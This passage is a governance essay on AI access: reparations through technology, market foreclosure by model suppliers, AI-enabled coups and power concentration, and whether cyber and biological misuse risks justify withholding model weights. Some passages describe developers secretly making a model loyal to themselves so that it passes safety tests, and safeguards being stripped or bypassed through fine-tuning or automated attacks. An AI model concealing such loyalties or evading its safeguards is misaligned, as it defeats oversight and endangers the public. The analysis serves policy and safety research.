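Minerals are different because a whole country can own them. The Democratic Republic of Congo is the largest source of tantalum, a metal used in electronic components. UN investigators reported in 2024 that a rebel group, M23, had captured a major mining area at Rubaya and was taxing the ore. Anyone who buys that ore helps pay an armed group for something that belongs to the Congolese people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a wider version of the problem, in which international rules let political elites sell a country's resources and keep the proceeds.

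The Congolese claim is to the revenue, safe working conditions and perhaps help processing the ore at home. Phones and cars also contain tantalum, so AI companies would owe only part of what is owed. If a government sells minerals at a fair price and spends the money on its people, the buyer owes nothing more on this ground.

### Gains from wrongs that others committed

Daniel Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people can owe something for an injustice they had no part in. His argument bears on AI companies, which never ran plantations and were founded after most former colonies became independent. Obligations usually come from what a person has done, such as making a promise or damaging someone's property, but Butt thinks they can also come from benefiting. Someone who sincerely condemns an injustice should not want its effects to last, and so cannot consistently keep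 the gains while the victims still bear the losses. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw on this idea when they suggest that technologists have a special reason to help remedy unjust economic practices they profit from.

The idea that people should give up what they gain from others' injustice is convincing when someone unknowingly receives stolen goods. It is less convincing when an arsonist burns down a bakery and the honest baker across the street gains its customers, since few people think that baker must hand over the extra profit. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) argues that a strong duty to give up such gains arises only when further conditions hold. Barry and Wiens (2014) criticize defenders of the idea for neglecting cases in which it is implausible to make the beneficiaries pay.

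Another difficulty is that the principle directs beneficiaries to the victims of the particular wrong they gained from. A company that had inherited money from the colonial rubber trade in Congo would owe more to a Congolese farmer than to an equally poor farmer in Nepal. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* questions whether it should matter that the gain and the loss have the same source, and it should not matter to anyone who cares mainly about need.

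The principle is also hard to apply to AI because some of the benefits are hard to measure. Some of the wealth behind today's universities and investment funds came from slavery and empire, but it has mixed with the proceeds of two centuries of other work, and no one can say what share of an AI company's value it explains. The gain from cheap labelling is recent and much easier to estimate, as the difference between what workers received and a fair wage. But a company that set those wages owes the money because it treated people badly, not because it innocently benefited. The innocent beneficiaries are the model's users, including Kenyan students, and it would be simpler and fairer to collect from the company than from them.

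Butt (2014), in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, considers a modified principle that leaves aside whether anyone may enforce the duty. This version could give a company a moral reason to share its gains without giving a government the right to take them.

### Why pay in AI rather than money?

A debtor cannot normally insist on paying with its own products. Suppose a government owes Jamaica $100 million and a company offers to settle the debt with AI subscriptions worth $100 million at list price. The subscriptions would cost the company far less than that to provide, and money would let Jamaicans choose something they might prefer, such as clinics.

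CARICOM makes the strongest argument for reparations in the form of technology, because it matches the remedy to the wrong. British colonial policy denied colonists the chance to manufacture goods such as nails, though they could still buy British ones. An AI subscription does not make up for that, since it is another finished product from abroad. Computers that the country owns, training for its engineers, research posts, and the right to adapt models and sell the results would come closer.

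A government that owes reparations may not own the technology either. CARICOM addresses its demands to European governments, but most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A commentary in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) notes that technology transfer involves the private sector worldwide. It finds a similar problem with debt relief, since Jamaica owes most of its external debt to China and multilateral institutions. Britain cannot hand over an American company's model. It could pay for access, chips or training, but giving Jamaica the money might be better.

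Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that rich countries are not transferring the money. That is a good reason for poorer countries to accept cheap AI, but not to treat it as settling their claims. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Beyond Africa*, help counts as reparation only if the giver acknowledges the wrong, accepts responsibility and intends to repair the harm; otherwise it is ordinary cooperation. A discounted AI tutor may teach a child equally well either way, but a government that accepts it as cooperation has not given up its claim to reparation.

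### Does foreign AI repair dependence or deepen it?

The UN Permanent Forum on People of African Descent, an advisory body, asks for both access to technology and independence. Its *Preliminary Conclusions and Recommendations of the Fourth session* (2025) treat access to digital infrastructure and participation in developing technology as essential parts of reparation, and call for "technological sovereignty". The Accra commitments likewise affirm a freedom to produce and develop without "external domination and conditionalities".

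Access to a model that runs on a foreign company's computers does not give a country that freedom. If Jamaica had accepted accounts for Anthropic's newest models as compensation, the American order of June 2026 against foreign users would have revoked it. A country whose compensation can be cancelled by someone else is still exposed to the same kind of power that the compensation was meant to make up for.

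Every country imports most of its technology, so depending on imports is not always harmful. Birhane's concern is most serious where a foreign product stops a local one from developing. For instance, a small firm in Accra building an assistant in Twi, a Ghanaian language, may not survive competition from a free American chatbot that handles Twi badly but does everything else well. Yet the same firm could build its assistant on a foreign open-weight model, which its original developer cannot take back. Foreign AI can therefore help or hinder local industry, depending on whether local people may adapt and keep it.

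A government that refused foreign AI until it could build its own would make today's patients and pupils suffer for a wrong that others committed. It makes more sense to use what is available and spend any compensation on local skills and computers, which would meet current needs while gradually reducing dependence on foreign AI.

### What history adds to present need

Past injustice can identify who owes a country something. When a claim rests on need alone, each rich country or company can say that someone else should meet it. A claim based on past injustice can also outlast need. The World Bank classes Barbados as high-income, so its claim from need is fairly weak, but if Britain owes Barbadians for slavery, their later success does not cancel the debt. And a country that is owed a debt should not have to accept the conditions that donors attach to aid.

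Need and history can also favour different countries. Nepal is far poorer than Barbados but, unlike Barbados, was never a colony. If Britain had money for AI tutors in only one of them, Nepal would have the stronger claim based on need, and Barbados would have the stronger claim based on history. The Accra commitments do not address this conflict. They base their call for AI on slavery and colonialism but ask for access for developing countries in general.

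Need and past injustice both support the claims of a country such as Malawi, which is very poor and was under British rule until 1964. Its colonial history strengthens its claim on Britain in particular, even if another donor could help just as easily. That history adds much less to its claim on the companies that own the models, unless they have themselves wronged Malawians or traceably profited from the injustice.

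## Does restricting access concentrate power?

A company can gain power by deciding who may use its models. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard warned of this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), after a group of experts, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed that governments license the development of the most capable models. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against every misuse, just as nobody can make a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. A developer that has to guarantee safety can therefore offer the public only a narrow service. Its staff keep the full model, which they can study, retrain and use to build the next one, so their lead grows. Howard feared that the groups with full access "could become more powerful than any state".

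Howard also thought restriction would fail, because thieves can copy a model's weights and volunteers could train a new model on linked gaming computers. If ordinary people could train a model this way, restriction would not concentrate power for long. His worry about concentrated power is more convincing if only thieves, governments and large companies can evade the rules. He estimated that training such a model would cost about $100 million, which many large companies could afford.

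Restricted access could give a supplier power over other businesses, a small group power over its rivals and the public, or one state power over others.

### Commercial power

A supplier forecloses a market when it weakens its competitors by using its control of something they need. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) presents a formal model of how this could happen in AI when a company sells developers access to its AI model and also sells its own application. Anthropic is in this position because its programming tool, Claude Code, competes with products such as Cursor and Replit that run on Anthropic's models.

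Suppose the company gives its rivals slower or less reliable service. Some of their customers move to its own application, but some rivals leave and stop paying for access. In the model, the company gives its own application better service than its rivals when

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the gain from winning customers. It depends on how strongly the AI model affects an application's quality (α), the company's profit margin on its own application (m), that application's market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the loss of fees, which depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a rival takes part in the market (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service (η) and the quality that rivals get (q). Discrimination is therefore more tempting when margins are high, and less tempting when access fees are high or rivals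 leave readily. A company might also treat developers well until they have built their products around its model, and then worsen the service until staying is barely better than leaving.

Restricted release offers another method, which is to keep the better model from competitors altogether. Besanson measures it with two numbers:

- Tier gap = (frontier capability − public capability) / frontier capability
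- Partner exclusivity = the share of paying customers shut out of the frontier model

For example, if the public model scores 60 on a test and the restricted one scores 80, the tier gap is 20/80, or 0.25. If 950 of the company's 1,000 paying customers cannot use the restricted model, partner exclusivity is 0.95. Multiplying the two gives about 0.24. Besanson proposes several triggers for regulation, including a product above 0.2 without adequate transparency. He estimates the product for Mythos Preview in cybersecurity at 0.24 to 0.38. The exclusivity figure behind this estimate is rough, since a dozen partners among more than 300,000 business customers would put exclusivity very close to 1.

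His proposition on tiers has two parts. If the company shuts out some customers, its gain from foreclosure rises as the tier gap widens. If there is a tier gap, its gain rises as it shuts out more customers. The gain lasts for as long as the company withholds the better model, because competition among public models does not remove it. The result depends on these assumptions:

- There is one supplier. The chance to switch to another developer appears only as part of the number for how readily rivals leave.
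- The rival developers are all alike.
- Customers choose by price and quality, according to a standard formula called logit demand.
- An application's quality is a weighted average of the AI model's quality and the developer's own work.
- The supplier's costs rise with the square of the quality of service it provides.
- The supplier's own application uses the better model, while service on the public model and the supplier's range of other businesses stay the same.

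Besanson's proof leaves out an important cost of shutting out a rival. It includes the customers the company's own application wins, but not what the rival would have paid for the better model. Elsewhere in the paper, the loss of such fees restrains the company. A developer may well earn more by selling its new model to everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The gain from shutting out rivals would also shrink or end if another developer released a comparable model, which is possible in a market with several leading developers. So Besanson has identified a plausible motive for foreclosure, but has not shown that any company acted on it. He adds that a restriction that profits the company can still benefit society if it prevents enough harm.

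The model applies better to programming tools than to banks. Anthropic does not compete with the European banks that were waiting for Mythos, so it would not gain their customers by shutting them out. Any competitive gain would go to the banks that had access.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms with early access more than doubled the number of security flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. Attackers exploited a smaller share of those flaws, and the firms fixed them as quickly as before. These gains came partly at the expense of independent researchers, whom software companies pay for each flaw they report. Researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, so they moved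 to other code rather than leaving the business. The Chinese firms in the comparison follow different disclosure rules, which could affect the results. Mosk also measured flaws rather than sales, so it is still unclear whether access has won the selected firms any customers.

### Political power

A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could secretly make a system loyal to themselves, which passes its safety tests and later goes into military use. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion and designing weapons.

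Only the last of these depends on restricted access. A president could fill a ministry with obedient copies of a model that anyone can download. This would be dangerous because the ministry would lack people who might refuse an order.

Hadshar has since argued that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, she points out that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, so a group with a vast AI workforce might get round them. Suppose an agency's AI issues 10,000 decisions a day and the court that reviews them can hear 500 cases a year. Nearly every decision would stand unreviewed, even though the court kept all its legal powers.

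According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a company or country with a temporary lead could make its dominance permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited. Secrecy would make this easier. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that developers typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it, and expects that gap to grow as AI approaches the level of the best human experts. Only a few teams, security staff and company leaders would know what the newest systems could do, and only the leaders and some government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Even well-meaning leaders might then abuse their position, for instance by asking their AI how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had made earlier.

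These arguments are about what more capable systems would make possible, and no government has yet fallen in this way. They are still a reason to worry about restrictions that leave the best model with a few people inside one company or one branch of government. A restriction that also lets competing companies, courts and opposition parties use the model carries much less of this risk.

### Power over other countries

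A government that controls access to AI can cut off people who cannot vote in its elections, as the US did in June 2026. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Fried writes that the restrictions on Fable 5 challenged the AI companies' promise that their work would benefit all of humanity.

A government can also demand concessions by threatening to cut off access. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* considers whether Australia could respond by supplying its critical minerals only if it keeps its access to AI. It concludes that this would be a precarious position for a middle power, because Australia's minerals are valuable but give it less leverage over those who control the models and computing power than they have over Australia.

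The power this gives the supplying country depends on how much other countries rely on the service. Most ministries today would only be inconvenienced by losing a chatbot for a month, but losing the system that assesses tax returns or reads hospital scans could force a government to accept terms it would otherwise reject.

### Depending on a service that someone can withdraw

Even if the supplier or its government never threatened to cut off access, the philosopher Philip Pettit would still see a problem. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he links freedom to not depending on another's will, which he distinguishes from self-sufficiency, or not depending on anything. A Kenyan hospital can therefore rely on an American model without losing its freedom, just as it relies on imported scanners, but it loses that freedom if someone may take the model away at will.

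This complaint applies even when the service is good. The hospital's director may hesitate to criticise the supplier in public, or may accept a bad contract, because the hospital depends on the service. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) writes in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship". She accepts that Anthropic may have acted responsibly when it limited Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, but she objects that a single company made the decision without public deliberation or accountability to anyone.

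An AI company that can refuse customers has little power over them if other companies offer similar models. The complaint that restricting access concentrates power is therefore fairly weak for everyday chatbots and much stronger for a capability that only one company has. Stanger adds that lock-in can keep customers from switching even when they have alternatives.

*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea of freedom to AI, explains that people can be unfree even when nothing obstructs them. Philosophers in this tradition also think people can remain free under interference they control, such as a law they can challenge in court and vote to repeal. A rule that keeps a dangerous model from the public therefore need not dominate anyone if people have similar control over it. The argument supports giving people reasons for restrictions, a way to appeal them and a say in the rules,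 and supports releasing the model only where these are unavailable.

Pettit is replying to a critic who thinks the real wrong is subordination, meaning being someone's inferior. The complaint would cover fewer cases on that view. A rule that excludes people by nationality arguably ranks some people below others, but a supplier's right to end a contract with a bank probably does not.

### Does wide release spread power?

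Releasing a model's weights takes away the developer's power to withdraw it and lets users keep sensitive data to themselves. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models, found that these users valued this control and the stability that came with it, and complained that companies' own services were opaque, unstable and invasive of their privacy. The study calls what they gained "autonomy under constraint" and distinguishes it from democratisation. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights also make it easier for competitors to enter the market, but adds that this does not settle whether a developer should release any particular model.

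In Besanson's terms, releasing the frontier model reduces partner exclusivity to zero. But people with the same model can get very different results from it. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) points out that once everyone has the same software, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Computing power is easy to buy, so influence over AI would follow existing wealth and power more closely. Some people might prefer this to rule by whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough, because many companies and governments own computers. Bostrom also describes a case in which openness helps a small group. If AI needed only one final insight, a few people could add it to everyone else's published work and take the lead. He concludes that the overall effect of openness on who holds power is ambiguous.

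Computing power matters more with newer models, because they can produce better answers by working on a question for longer. A rule of thumb from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) implies that using 100 times as much computing power on a question improves the answer about as much as training the model with 25 times as much. The gain can level off, and it tends to be largest for long problems and those with checkable answers, such as programming. A company with thousands of chips can therefore get much more from an open model than a university with eight. Ord expects open weights to be worth less to their users if most of the cost shifts from training a model to running it.

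Falling prices partly offset this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a given score on mid-range tests has fallen about 40-fold a year, and notes that small versions of open models run on ordinary servers. A clinic that needs advice of a certain quality can soon afford it. Cheaper AI does less for a tenant facing a landlord's agents, because the landlord can also buy more AI for the same money.

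Studies of open models mostly agree that release alone does not spread power very far. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds hierarchies among users of open models, based on computing power, data and expertise. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) cites research showing that downloads are highly concentrated. It also cites an argument that even the most open models do not allow meaningful participation while a few firms own most of the computing power. Chip supply is also highly concentrated. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

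Several proposals would therefore add public computing power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) opposes "openness at all costs" and calls for a research commons with enough resources to compete. Stanger wants libraries and other local institutions to run small AI systems under their own rules. She estimates a cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years for the first 100 to 150 institutions. These systems would give communities more independence, but they would not match the largest companies' systems at hacking or strategy.

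Wide release protects best against being cut off, since no foreign government can revoke a copy that a hospital already has. It also helps small developers compete, if they can afford to run the model. It protects less against a group seizing political power. Outsiders could inspect the model for hidden loyalties, and opposition parties could use it, but a government with far more computing power would keep its advantage. Release would also give the model to people who want to misuse it.

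### Other checks on power

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold decision-makers to account. Some ways of holding them to account allow dangerous models to stay restricted.

Audits can detect a supplier that favours itself. In Besanson's design, testers send identical requests at the same time through the supplier's own application and through the service it sells to developers. They compare speed and errors, and repeat the test for months to rule out temporary overload. To measure the gap between access tiers, they would give partners and excluded customers the same set of tasks. The results are never exact, because the supplier's own application may include search tools or instructions that developers do not get. An audit can only reveal unfair treatment, so someone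 else has to stop it.

Outside assessors who work with unreleased models can find dangers that customers never see. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally, and publishing reports on what those models can do, while keeping the weights secret. According to the essay, the same small group would still make the decisions, though with input from a wider range of people.

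Assessors need protection from the company they assess. Stanger gives the example of Facebook, which spent more than $200 million on an Oversight Board to rule on its content decisions. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking and rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board. Stanger doubts that universities could do the assessing, since many depend on AI companies for computing power. An assessor with a legal right of access, its own funding and the freedom to publish would be harder to ignore.

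Competition law can force a supplier to change its behaviour, but Besanson estimates that cases take five to ten years. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so he prefers duties that apply in advance. A company that restricts a model would have to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state the technical conditions for wider release. He judges that Anthropic met these duties in April 2026, partly because its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft. European banks could reasonably dispute that, since their need was much like JPMorgan's. Splitting AI companies from their applications would remove the motive to shut out competitors, but it would lose the savings from running both together, so Besanson keeps it as a last resort.

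Competition law and audits of prices and service do little to restrain a government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules on how governments may use advanced AI, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A law could, for example, require military AI to refuse unlawful orders and keep records that a court can inspect. Without such laws, the limits may come from a supplier's terms of use. Fried describes Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over the military use of Claude, which shows that a company may resist its own government. But citizens have no more control over a company's terms than over a secret government policy.

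Government oversight can itself be secret. Stanger describes an order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models. The tests that determine which models the order covers are classified, and the government will not publish the detailed rules. The government may learn of dangers this way, but the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies fairly or use the models for their own purposes.

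Legal limits also depend on the cooperation of the people they are meant to restrain. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient, and says it is unclear how easy the problem is to solve. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal to share the most capable systems among several institutions would help. If a legislature, the courts and independent auditors can use the same model as the executive, and have enough computing power to check the executive's work, they are more likely to notice when it breaks the rules. Perhaps a few thousand vetted people would need access for this.

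Foreign users would gain little from such an arrangement, because those institutions answer to their own countries' citizens. A contract that guarantees notice before withdrawal would protect a Kenyan hospital from a company cutting off access without warning, but a new government order could override it. If the model is safe enough to release, a copy of the weights on the hospital's own computers gives much better protection.

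## When does the risk of harm justify withholding a model?

Once a hospital has its own copy of a model's weights, nobody can take the model away, and the same is true of a criminal gang. That is one reason for withholding some models, but the full argument has five premises:

1. The model adds materially to what an attacker could already do.
2. Defences cannot keep pace.
3. The resulting harm would be grave.
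4. Nobody can undo a release of the weights.
5. No milder measure would be enough.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* made most of this case in 2023, as a forecast. It accepted that open release had done more good than harm up to then, and that the models of the time arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. But it expected some near-future models to be too risky to release openly, at least at first. There is now evidence on several of the premises.

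The fourth premise applies only to weights. Someone could accept the whole argument against publishing a model's weights and still support public access to the model through a service with safeguards.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger that releasing a model adds to the danger people already pose with search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and existing models. Suppose ten people a year break into hospital networks with existing tools, and 14 would if a new model were released. The marginal risk of releasing the model is then four break-ins a year.

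Both sides of the debate accept marginal risk as the test. Supporters of open release need it because otherwise critics could blame a model for repeating what any library contains, while supporters of restriction need it because a rule that leaves attackers just as capable burdens honest users without protecting anyone. They disagree mainly about how large the marginal risk is, and the answer can change. Toh and Jain note that in 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency also advised building the capacity to act as capabilities grew.

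The answer also depends on which existing tools a model is compared with. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Another open model at that level would add little to what attackers already have, while publishing the weights of the strongest closed model would add much more.

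Comparing each new model only with the tools already available can understate the risk when many releases follow one another. If each of ten releases raises attackers' chance of success by 10%, each increase looks small, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. Evaluators can avoid this by also comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed date.

A new tool may also increase the number of people who attempt attacks. If the tool in the hospital example attracted another 1,000 attackers with the same success rate, there would be 28 break-ins, and the marginal risk would be 18 break-ins rather than four. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that AI agents have sharply reduced the skill needed to attack computer systems, which makes the number of potential attackers hard to predict.

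### Evidence on cyberattacks

The most demanding public test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with help from a US security firm and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with no deliberately planted way in, where the models had to take control of the research systems without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network, and AISI recorded three successes in its ten attempts.

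Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It also describes the test's limits:

- The models' safeguards were off.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders.
- Some standard protections were off, and the software lacked recent updates.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended.
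- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the most important information for estimating marginal risk. The models could have done better with a human guide or a larger budget. The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

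A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, tested models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that by November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical.

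The first premise is therefore well supported for the strongest models without safeguards, but less clearly so for models that attackers can already match. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, a July 2026 operation, as the first documented ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI model. They also report that someone used open-source software to direct an autonomous attack on Thailand's finance ministry. These attacks are evidence of danger, but they also raise the baseline for measuring how much risk the next release would add.

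### Evidence on biological weapons

The best experiment on biology measured marginal risk quite directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants could use the internet but not AI, and the rest could use both, including leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with some safeguards off.

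Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through almost every stage of the work. But the models often gave wrong answers on a harder task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is evidence against mid-2025 models helping novices a great deal, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit. It did not test trained biologists or measure how many more people might try if they had help.

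Models have improved since then. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the model before release, including versions with safeguards removed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes it as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step up. Neither assessment shows how many more novices would now succeed in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues found that models helped people less in the laboratory than their strong scores on biology tests suggested, so a new trial with current models would be more informative than another written test.

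Many people still worry more about biological risks than cyberattacks because the worst outcome is much graver. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that kills a million people is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. But this calculation depends on an accurate probability, and imagining a large enough disaster can make any ban look justified. A developer or government that withholds a model should therefore have some evidence that the model makes the disaster more likely.

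### Can defenders keep up?

Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term, partly because attacking costs less than defending. They think that in the long run the same technology may give many more organisations access to good security testing.

There are already signs of that, such as Mosk's finding that firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws without taking longer to fix them. Haigh also said that the tools and standards to protect the UK against AI-powered attacks already exist, but that organisations need to apply them much faster and fix flaws within hours rather than days. So defenders could keep pace in many cases, but many currently don't. This supports restricting a dangerous cyber capability while they catch up, for as long as a restriction can hold.

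Defending against a new disease takes longer than defending against a cyberattack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine usually takes years to develop, and people then have to receive it one by one. The premise about defences is therefore stronger for biology than for cyberattacks, although there is better evidence that AI adds to the abilities of cyberattackers.

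### Irreversible release and milder measures

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that there is no "undo" function for published weights. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a safer version, but someone who wants to exploit the flaw has no reason to install it. Toh and Jain add that safety tests apply only to the version the developer tested. Once the weights are public, other people can retrain the model, merge it with another or connect it to new tools. Nobody has to test the results, and the original developer may not know they exist.

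A developer should meet a higher standard of evidence before releasing a model that might be dangerous, because a release can't be undone. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can still release it next year, though that won't help people who needed it this year. Irreversibility alone doesn't justify withholding anything, since publishing a cookbook is also irreversible.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private has milder options than withholding the model. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on public sale despite rating it Critical. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company said the public version has stricter safeguards against helping with risky cyber tasks, and that people who want broader access must pass an extra security review. If those safeguards work, the danger justifies withholding only some of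 the model's capabilities.

Safeguards on hosted models can fail. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for getting past the protections of even the best-defended systems. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's customisation service. But a developer that hosts a model can detect such attempts and repair the fault. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. If OpenAI had already published the early version's weights, anyone could have kept using it.

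A developer can also take the milder step of leaving dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data. AISI assessed this method on open-weight models of proteins and found that it removed the intended knowledge while leaving other abilities intact. However, someone who has the missing data may be able to undo this protection by training the model further. Withholding a specialised biological model also achieves little if a coding agent can rebuild it from the published paper, and AISI has begun to test whether agents can do this.

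The fifth premise therefore counts much more strongly against publishing a dangerous model's weights than against offering the model with safeguards. A developer that wants to exclude the public altogether from a closed service should explain why neither filters nor vetting would reduce the risk enough.

### Who suffers from misuse?

The people who gain from a model's release may not be the ones it harms. Suppose a developer in San Francisco publishes a model, a start-up in Berlin builds a successful product on it, and a gang uses it to shut down a district hospital in Malawi. The patients had no part in the decision to publish and gained little from the product. Someone who only adds up benefits and harms might still favour the release, but anyone who gives priority to the worst off would have reason to oppose it.

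Poorer countries are more exposed to the harm a released model could cause. Their hospitals and ministries often run old software and have few security staff, so a successful cyberattack may do more damage and take longer to repair. In an epidemic, they would have fewer doctors and might wait longer for vaccines, as many did during COVID-19. This unequal exposure is the distributive argument for restriction, although fairness is usually assumed to favour wide release.

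The evidence that poor countries would suffer most is still limited. Criminals who want a ransom have a reason to choose victims who can pay. Of two recent attacks, one hit Thailand, a middle-income country, and the other hit the UK. TRT Haber reported that the AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions left millions of benefit claimants without many of its online services into a fifth day. Although the UK is a rich country, the people affected were often poor.

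Cheaper attacks could make poor countries more attractive targets. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks rather than change what attackers want. A gang that pays a skilled team for weeks of work needs a large ransom to make a profit. If an AI agent can do the same work for a few hundred dollars, a small clinic may be worth attacking.

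The main reply to this argument is that restriction also keeps defensive tools from the people it is meant to protect. A security team in Lilongwe that cannot use the model may leave flaws unfixed for a better-equipped attacker to find. Past controls have had this effect. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added software for breaking into computers to its list. According to Happe and colleagues, the change hindered researchers who reported flaws across borders and companies that paid foreigners to find them. The United States declined to adopt the rule as written, and negotiators later narrowed it.

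The reply is strongest where attackers already have comparable tools, because excluding the team in Lilongwe then weakens only the defence. Where attackers lack such tools, publishing the weights would help both the team and the gang, and the gang may be quicker to use them. Admitting the team as a vetted user would give it the defensive benefit without giving the gang the model.

Many organisations could not use such access anyway. A rural hospital with no security staff needs its software supplier to find and fix the flaws, and someone to install the fix. Even in Britain, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed. A rule that restricts a model for the sake of poorly defended countries should therefore come with help to strengthen their defences. Without that help, the distributive argument justifies much less than its supporters claim.

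### The innocent majority

Almost everyone who wants a powerful model intends no harm with it, so withholding it seems to punish millions of people for what a few might do. If a model had a billion users and one in a million wanted to cause a disaster, withholding it to stop those 1,000 people would deny access to the other 999,999,000.

Restricting a model burdens honest users without quite punishing them, because punishment implies blame. A speed limit restricts careful drivers too, without accusing them of anything. But those drivers still lose time because of other people, and honest users likewise have a fair complaint if a restriction burdens them more than it needs to. The burden is also uneven, since a block on hacking tools may cost an independent security researcher much of her income, while someone who uses AI to write letters may never notice it.

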